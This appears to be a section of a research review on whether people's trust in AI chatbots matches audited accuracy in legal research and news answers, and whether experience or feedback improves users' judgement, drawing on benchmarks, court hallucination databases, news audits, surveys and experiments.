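*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of points (about nine on average) that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered the questions and could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it contained every point and its citations were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, and the weakest passed on 12.6%.

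Claude failed 57% of the questions but earned 85% of the available credit. With so many points to cover, even a good answer can easily miss one, so a failed answer would not necessarily mislead someone. If a model got each of nine points right 91% of the time, independently, it would pass only 43% of questions. But across all the models, about 41% of failures involved a point that the lawyers had marked as most important.

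Readers are also unlikely to notice what an answer leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, points out that a lawyer can catch a fake citation by looking it up, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. A lawyer who checks every citation in an answer may therefore still trust it too much.

How much trust a model deserves also depends on whether it can search and on the area of law. Claude Opus 4.8 gave passing answers to 42.9% of questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. On average, models gave passing answers to 44.2% of health law questions and 14.9% of family law questions. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

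*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. With GPT-5, the range was 8% to 36%, depending on the search method and the body of law. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because a narrower count came out higher for some systems even though it should include only contradicted claims.

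Das and colleagues also found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of ordinary citizens, which is a reason not to apply the error rate on experts' questions to everyone. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often describe their problems in lay terms or start from popular misconceptions, which a model may accept and build on. That is plausible, but *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* says there is no empirical evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice to the public.

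The ratings that Schneiders and colleagues collected, together with these error rates, suggest that people overtrusted the models of 2024. Participants were about as willing to act on GPT-4o's advice as on a lawyer's, even when they knew the source. The closely related GPT-4 hallucinated more often than tools that did so on a sixth to a third of questions. This evidence is not conclusive, because the accuracy tests used American research questions rather than everyday British ones, and nobody measured how often the lawyers were wrong.

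Human legal work can also contain many errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. The court's staff had about four minutes per case. The court should not have granted judgment in 4% of the cases, and it should have awarded less in another 10%.

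### Do people check before they act?

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 first-person accounts on Reddit of using AI for a real legal problem. About 17% of the writers said they had checked the advice independently, for example against an official source, with a professional or with another model. In about 20% of the threads, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was still time to change course.

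Most writers reported neither, but people who check do not always mention it, so the true share who acted on unchecked advice could be much lower. Some checks were weak. Fifteen writers compared several models' answers, which helps only if the models do not make the same mistake. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit may also differ from those who don't.

### Invented citations in court

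Court filings provide the best-known evidence that lawyers trust models too much. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote in the order that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves. According to the legal software company Vaquill, about two-thirds were American in October, partly because American court records are easier to search.

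Misplaced trust can persist after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted editing the brief with generative AI and not checking the citations afterwards. The lawyer also submitted a new version, which dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

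A rule requiring checks is not enough either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations.

### Why the count is not a rate

To calculate a rate of overreliance, we would need to know how many wrong answers people received and how many of those they accepted. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only part of the second number. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation, so an invented case does not appear if a lawyer spots and deletes it or if nobody notices it.

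The database can't be used to measure how often people miss invented cases, because it leaves out the drafts in which they caught them. Suppose 1,000 filings with invented cases reach the courts. If chatbots had put invented cases into 1,100 drafts, people missed the problem in 91% of them, but if there were 100,000 such drafts, people missed it in only 1%. The database also can't be used to measure underreliance, because it has no record of lawyers throwing away correct answers.

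For the same reason, the database cannot show whether lawyers are more careful than people representing themselves. Self-represented people may use chatbots more, and many lack subscriptions to the legal research databases that lawyers use to check citations.

A fall in the count also doesn't show that people have become more careful. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mainly credits better models for the decline. If models invent fewer citations, the count will fall even if people check no more often. It could also fall while misgrounded citations become more common, since courts are less likely to notice them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models as automatic citation checkers, and all of them struggled with the subtler errors.

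Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. If that is even roughly right, AI-assisted filings far outnumber the cases in the database, which fits Charlotin's view that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But many of those filings may never have contained a wrong citation, so dividing the number of cases by the number of AI-assisted filings would not give a rate of overreliance.

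### How much do experiments tell us?

Experiments can solve this problem because the researchers know which answers are wrong, but law has far fewer such experiments than medicine. In medicine, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice they gave to doctors, and Bean and colleagues followed lay people from their first chatbot message to their final decision. Nobody appears to have done the same with practising lawyers or with people who have a legal problem. Williams found no research on whether people representing themselves can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

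Existing controlled studies mostly involve law students and focus on speed and quality of work. Worledge and colleagues list three earlier ones, with 59 law students, 206 law students and four lawyers respectively. In their own experiment, 66 law students reviewed debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Students with an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the case file were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster.

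This is good evidence that such an assistant can help, but higher accuracy alone does not show that the students could tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. The students also had legal training and the full case file, so we can learn little from the result about a tenant who asks a chatbot whether a landlord can evict them.

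## Does the audience's trust in AI news answers match audited accuracy?

The right answer to a question about the news can change from one day to the next. A model's training ends months before users ask it about today's news, so it has to search the web and identify which reports are current. Two large audits have measured how well chatbots do this, and several surveys have measured how much people trust them. The audit and survey figures may not be directly comparable.

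### What the broadcasters' audit found

The largest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, based on what their audiences had searched for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added their own questions. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, and the main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

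The journalists checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed views to the broadcaster that weren't in the broadcaster's reporting. They rated an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of answers, and 20% had serious accuracy problems.

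| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini's answers had significant problems about twice as often as the other assistants' answers, almost entirely because of its sourcing. It had the smallest share of answers with serious factual errors, although it did worse on quotations. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%.

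The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. People who ask without such a request may see fewer claims falsely credited to a broadcaster. But many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites and lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have fewer good sources in ordinary use.

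Some of the mistakes were obvious. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Readers would miss others in a quick check. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which sounds like a small share. The source had investigated only 29 of the 219, so the meaningful figure was 25 out of 29.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in language probably explain some of this variation, but the EBU accepts that journalists may also have applied the ratings differently. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, though the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. Nobody rated ordinary news articles by the same criteria, so we can't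 say how much worse the assistants were than the journalism they drew on.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance given samples of 362 and 237 answers. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which would make it look larger.

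### Questions about the same day's news

Chatbots did much better in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, an audit by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026). For 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 2,100 questions about specific details, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks. Each question had five possible answers. Six chatbots answered them with web search switched on, typically within a day of the article's publication.

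In a separate test, the researchers changed one detail in each question to create a false premise and added the answer option "insufficient information to answer".

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
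| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Choosing from a list of answers raises the chatbots' usual scores. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues also had the chatbots answer in their own words. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% overall, and by 11 to 13 points for the strongest models.

Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English maritime reports gave it as 10% to 12%. In about a third of all errors in the audit, the chatbot had found a relevant source that differed from the BBC article, so some of these answers may not have been false. The Hindi gap may also be smaller for people in India, because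 the researchers sent every question from American servers, and the Hindi service carried more of the local stories on which chatbots are less accurate in any language.

The results for false premises are striking but harder to apply to ordinary use. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025 the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from a different organisation. A chatbot that answers 53% fails the test, and its user gets the right number with the wrong source. The test covered only 100 English questions per model, and Suzgun and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

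Chatbots seem to handle well-known falsehoods better. In August 2026, the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers have often written about such claims, which probably makes them easier to catch than one altered detail in a recent news story. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had written about them.

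### Why the two audits look so different

One audit found a significant problem in 45% of answers and another found over 90% correct, mostly because they defined failure differently.

| What counts as a failure | Answers that fail |
|---|---|
| Any problem, however small (EBU) | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, however small (EBU) | 48% |
| Any significant problem (EBU) | 45% |
| Wrong when answering in its own words, one day (Suzgun and colleagues) | 29% to 30% |
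| Significant accuracy problem (EBU) | 20% |
| Wrong choice from five options, average chatbot (Suzgun and colleagues) | 12% |
| Wrong choice from five options, best chatbot (Suzgun and colleagues) | 4% |

The order of the two audits reverses if we compare only the accuracy of answers in the chatbot's own words. Suzgun and colleagues found errors in 29% to 30% of these answers, while the EBU found serious inaccuracies in 20%. The questions from Suzgun and colleagues were harder in one respect, since they asked for details that only a few articles might contain. The EBU's questions were easier to look up, but the answers were longer and so had more opportunities for error.

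The two audits also tested different models. The EBU tested free versions from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the chatbots in the later audit were newer. This probably accounts for some of the better results, but no chatbot answered the same questions in both audits, so we can't tell how much. Developers have released stronger models since both audits.

Neither audit gives a single error rate for the news answers that people actually receive. In the EBU's audit, the error rate varied widely by question. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

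### What people say about their trust

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Other surveys asked different questions and got very different results.

| Survey | People | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
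| Digital News Report, 2026 | Everyone surveyed | They trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | Chatbot users | They trust news from chatbots | 44% |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | Non-users | They trust news from chatbots | 17% |
| BBC and Ipsos, 2025 | UK adults | They completely trust AI to summarise information accurately | Just over a third |
| BBC and Ipsos, 2025 | UK adults under 35 | The same | Almost half |
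| Pew, August 2025 | Americans who get news from chatbots | They at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate | About half |

The 20% figure mostly describes people with little or no experience of getting news from chatbots. If a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news, nearly four in five of those who trust chatbot news are non-users. The 44% figure for users is more relevant, but it doesn't show that experience raises trust, because people who distrust chatbots have less reason to use them.

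Trust also varies between countries, from relatively high in Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa to low in Germany, the United States and Britain, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The trade magazine Press Gazette reports a British figure of 6%. Yet in the survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which the EBU report summarises, more than a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI summaries. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under a year, so people probably think of different things when asked about "news from AI chatbots" and "summaries of information".

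People who see an error in an AI news answer may also lose trust in the news outlet it cites, even when the AI made the error. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, and people held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible. Perplexity, for instance, wrongly attributed to Czech Radio the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it.

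### How many users check?

In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so somewhere around 40% to 50% of those users say they regularly click through. The Decoder concludes that almost nobody clicks, but it compares the 4%, a share of all respondents, with the 44% of users who trust chatbot news.

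That probably overstates what they do. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible, and participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues inspected citations for only about a tenth of the answers that had them. Still, the survey doesn't suggest that users hardly ever check, since 44% of the chatbot users who click through say they do so to verify the news.

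Many users also think they have seen errors in chatbots' news answers. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, a third of those who get news from chatbots said they find it difficult to tell what is true, 24% said they find it easy, and most of the rest were unsure. Younger users were more likely than older ones to say they had seen inaccurate news (59% of those under 30, against 36% of those 65 and over). Younger users may notice more errors, or they may ask more questions.

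These reports cover only the errors people notice and any correct answers they wrongly doubt. If a fifth of answers contained a serious inaccuracy, as in the EBU audit, someone who read ten answers would have about a 90% chance of reading at least one that did. Yet 22% of users told Pew they rarely or never see inaccurate news from chatbots, and 29% weren't sure. This suggests that many errors go unnoticed, but the evidence is weak because most of these users rarely get news from chatbots and may ask easier questions than the EBU did.

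### Why one figure can't be subtracted from the other

The foreword to the EBU report calls the public's trust in AI summaries "misplaced confidence". If more than a third of British adults really believe that AI summaries are always accurate, they trust them too much, because a single error disproves that belief. But people may choose "completely" in a survey without meaning "always". They may also have been thinking of summaries of text they supply themselves, which is probably easier than answering questions about the news.

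The other surveys can't show overtrust or undertrust even in this limited way. The 44% in the Digital News Report is a share of people, while the 45% in the EBU audit is a share of answers. Suppose every user believes that 85% of chatbots' news answers are right. Users who require 80% accuracy would say they trust chatbots, and users who require 95% would say they don't. The survey could then report trust of 10%, 44% or 90%, depending only on users' standards.

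Even if a survey had asked people what share of answers they think are right, whether their trust matched accuracy would depend on how accuracy is measured. Someone who said 75% would be trusting chatbots too much if any significant problem makes an answer wrong, but too little if accuracy means picking the right option from a list of five.

The audits also tested only part of what people do with chatbots. Both asked single questions in new conversations. The Reuters Institute found that, among people who get news from chatbots, the most common use is asking follow-up questions about a story (42%), and a third ask how reliable a news source is.

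Trust and accuracy are measured in different units, but their rankings can be compared. If trust tracked accuracy, people should trust chatbots less where the answers are worse. India may be a counterexample. Trust in chatbot news is relatively high there, yet Hindi had the lowest accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues measured. But this is one country and one language, and many of the Indians surveyed may use chatbots in English.

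### What a proper study would need

To find out whether trust matches accuracy, researchers would have to measure both for the same answers. Participants would ask their usual chatbot their own news questions and estimate the probability that each answer contains nothing materially misleading. The researchers would also record whether participants opened a source, repeated the claim to someone or acted on it. Fact-checkers who hadn't seen the estimates would then judge the answers by the same definition, based on what was known on the day each answer was given. At least two should judge each answer, to show how much the error rate depends on the fact-checker.

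With these data, researchers could calculate calibration and discrimination in the usual way. They would need to report results separately by language and question type, since both affect the error rate. They would also need to note which answers had links, since links can raise trust.

Nobody appears to have measured people's trust in AI news answers and audited those same answers. One likely reason is the amount of checking required. If 300 people rated ten different answers each and a fifth of the answers were seriously inaccurate, the study would include about 600 bad answers, enough to measure how well people spot them. But all 3,000 answers would have to be checked. The EBU audit covered about that many and needed 271 journalists, some of whom reported that a single answer could take several hours.

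A cheaper version would add readers to an audit that is taking place anyway. Ordinary readers could rate the answers while the journalists marked them, when the news was still too recent for hindsight to help. The readers could also rate ordinary news articles that the journalists had marked by the same rules. This would show whether people trust chatbots too much or too little relative to the reporting they would otherwise read.

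## Does experience with chatbots improve users' judgement of them?

Users often don't find out which of a chatbot's answers were correct, so even someone who uses one every day and sees thousands of answers a year may not learn how often it is right.

### Learning with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how much ground-truth feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how sure they were. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth would be smoother if they were the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change each answer afterwards.

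In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had hidden instructions to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Switched if adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
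|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: 97 students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: 140 adults, with GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

People who got feedback relied much more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong, while the adviser's record made no significant difference for people who got none. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random. Nobody in it earned money for correct answers, so it also shows that feedback can work without the payments that Shaw and Nave combined it with.

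The rates were lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). In the first two experiments, the last question was one that students were very unsure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance.

The 67% therefore describes people who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. Trusting that adviser was sensible, but it led most of them into a mistake. Feedback taught people how reliable the adviser had been, which is different from learning to recognise its errors. In the last conversation of the first experiment, participants accepted 82% of the wrong answers and 76% of the correct ones.

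In the first experiment, participants whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the fifth question. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because participants can choose the opposite answer. Few seem to have reasoned this way, though four errors are weak evidence that the next answer will also be wrong.

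### Does trust only fall?

People relied heavily on the model from the start. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% of them adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models begins high and is "lost rather than gained".

Their third experiment suggests that feedback can raise trust as well as lower it, at least when people hold a firm opinion of their own. Feedback lowered reliance on the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21% and raised reliance on the always-right adviser from 38% to 67%, a difference too large to put down to chance. In the other experiments, reliance on a good adviser was already so high that it had little room to rise.

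### Why people learned so little without feedback

The experiments made it unusually hard to learn without feedback. In the first four conversations, each participant's initial answers were right on two questions and wrong on two. Both the good adviser and the bad one agreed with two of these answers and disagreed with two, so participants could not judge an adviser by comparing its answers with their own and had only its arguments to go by.

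In ordinary life, this comparison can help users judge a chatbot. Suppose a user is right about 90% of the two-option questions she feels sure of. A chatbot that is always right will agree with her on 90% of them, and one that is always wrong will agree on 10%, so she could tell them apart after a few questions. Jones and colleagues, however, chose questions on which confidence was a poor guide, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They also cite two earlier experiments, from 2000 and 2021, in which people learned something about the quality of human advice without feedback.

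If users judge an adviser by whether the adviser agrees with them, those with false beliefs will trust an adviser who shares them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs about AI, cites work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with limited feedback fall back on rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on AI too much or too little.

Participants without feedback resisted some of the bad arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But those who had resisted the always-wrong adviser were no less likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

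How far these results apply to everyday use is uncertain. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the conversations in the first lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Five conversations in one sitting are very different from months of use. The model's wrong advice was meant to persuade people of something false, so it may be more or less convincing than an accidental mistake.

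### Models against human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants recruited online. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

A good record also made more difference for the model than for human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the model's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

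This does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a human expert, because listeners had good reason to find the model more credible than these human advisers. The advisers had no special knowledge and had to argue for whichever side the researchers gave them, which on 48% of questions was the opposite of their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with 5% for GPT-5.

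The arguments probably mattered more than whether the adviser was human. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. They were about as likely to be persuaded as those who realised theirs was human (51% and 47%, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which group).

### When true claims had an advantage

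Correct arguments had an advantage mainly when people were confident in their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result, and found that the models persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of this advantage came from people who were confident and right, and so were hard to talk out of their answer.

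Students also needed discussion to tell true messages from false ones. In the third experiment, some students saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons, and they were no more likely to accept a true message than a false one. Perhaps conversation lets people who know something about a subject find flaws in a bad argument.

Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were not harder to mislead, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade in general. Shaw and Nave found something similar with their reasoning puzzles. The results are discouraging for users who consult a chatbot because they have no firm view, since participants without one were persuaded almost as easily by false claims as by true ones.

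### Do people know how well they did with AI?

Users can also learn from experience by noticing how well they do with a chatbot's help. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, 246 people had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. A much larger group who had done the problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

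Working through the problems did not correct people's expectations. Participants predicted beforehand that they would solve 16.0 with the model's help, and their estimate afterwards was slightly further from the truth. Their average estimate of what the model could do alone also rose, from 16.5 to 17.7, while its actual score was 13.7. A few impossible entries distort the average estimates for the model, but estimates also rose in groups without such entries. Participants got no feedback on which answers were right.

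The second experiment does not support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. It offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment and included people who worked without AI.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimated number solved | Overestimate | AUC of confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by about four problems and were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The model raised people's scores and their estimates by the same amount. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found no significant difference in self-assessment between those who had used AI and those who had not. Both groups in that experiment slightly underestimated their scores on a six-question test.

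Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on which part of the work people hand over. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) asked people to make diagnostic decisions with different kinds of AI support or none. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no support. People who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. One speculative explanation for the overconfidence is that people who gather the facts themselves feel that the conclusion is partly theirs.

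Knowing more about AI does not seem to solve the problem. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlations were about 0.2, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. People rated their own understanding, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may overrate her test score for the same reason. These results cast doubt on whether self-declared expertise protects people, but they are not evidence that learning about AI makes people's judgement worse.

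Many participants gave themselves little chance to notice mistakes. In the first experiment, 59% said they relied heavily on the model, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* says most users rarely sent more than one message per question. The average in the first experiment was about 2.4 messages per question, so a minority must have sent many more.

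### What a run of confident errors does

When a system displays a useful confidence score and people get immediate feedback, they can learn quickly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a simulated question-answering system and a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence score. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then found out whether the answer was correct.

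The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer with confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would therefore judge about 91% of all answers correctly. Participants who saw only normal answers judged 89% correctly, close to the best possible, in a session that typically lasted less than seven minutes.

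For another group, the researchers had the system answer ten questions normally, then give five wrong answers in a row with at least 70% confidence, then answer the remaining 45 normally. This group bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents for the others, and earned less. Correct answers with low confidence scores did less damage.

A second experiment varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect, while five lowered bets by about 1.4 cents. Participants who saw five errors were still betting less at the end, although they had largely recovered their ability to use the confidence scores. By then they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for those who saw none.

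Participants could bet heavily that an answer was wrong as well as that it was right, so the size of a bet shows how sure they were of their own verdict. It is not quite a measure of trust in the system, which is how Dhuliawala and colleagues treat it. The participants' caution was also reasonable, since they could not know that the bad run was over.

Doubt also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people's bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected subject and by 0.5 cents on the other. This spread makes sense if a system's errors in one subject are a sign of errors elsewhere, but chatbots' abilities are often less closely related than people expect.

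These results may not carry over to chatbots that offer neither scores nor feedback, and people may also forget a bad answer between sessions.

### What users say about meeting errors

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. About half (49%) said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

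Some participants described new habits. One said they had "started to critically question things much more", and about 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for instance by being more careful at work or with important decisions. Nobody checked whether participants behaved as they described.

Ryser and colleagues interpret the survey responses as a sign that users calibrate their trust to the context. The survey cannot establish this, because it did not measure how accurate the models were or how often users accepted wrong answers. A user whose trust did not change might be mistaken, or might always have expected errors. Some of the reported loss of trust came from the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and apparently had not known about hallucinations before.

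### Following users for weeks and months

Studies that follow people over time find that use and trust do not always rise and fall together. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students after a lecture that introduced an assistant and again after a longer project. After the lecture, 49% trusted the assistant more than before and 17% trusted it less. Of those whose trust had risen, 49% trusted it still more after the project, but 40% trusted it less. The project may have revealed faults that the lecture did not, though its tasks were probably also harder.

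*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9, while both their positive and their negative attitudes to it weakened. Surveys of programmers had also found that use rose as trust fell, but that could reflect a change in who answered, whereas this study questioned the same people each time. Perhaps AI had become an ordinary tool that they no longer felt strongly about.

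Hümmer, Durner and colleagues come closer to comparing belief with accuracy in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, but the share of people who believed theirs was correct was 35 percentage points higher.

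This is weak evidence about learning. Between 21 and 36 people took part each time, and the rise in daily use may partly reflect changes in who they were. The question about belief was also meant only for those who had used ChatGPT on the problem, while the accuracy figure appears to include everyone.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes two studies of people using AI in their own field. Logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Whether chess players improved after receiving AI feedback depended on how they engaged with it. Neither result shows whether ordinary chatbot users become better at spotting wrong answers. Nobody appears to have followed the same users for months and measured both their confidence in individual answers and whether those answers were right.

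### Why frequent users may differ

Without such a study, the effect of experience is hard to isolate. Li and Aral found that people who often used generative AI trusted AI search answers more, but this could be because people who trust chatbots have more reason to keep using them.

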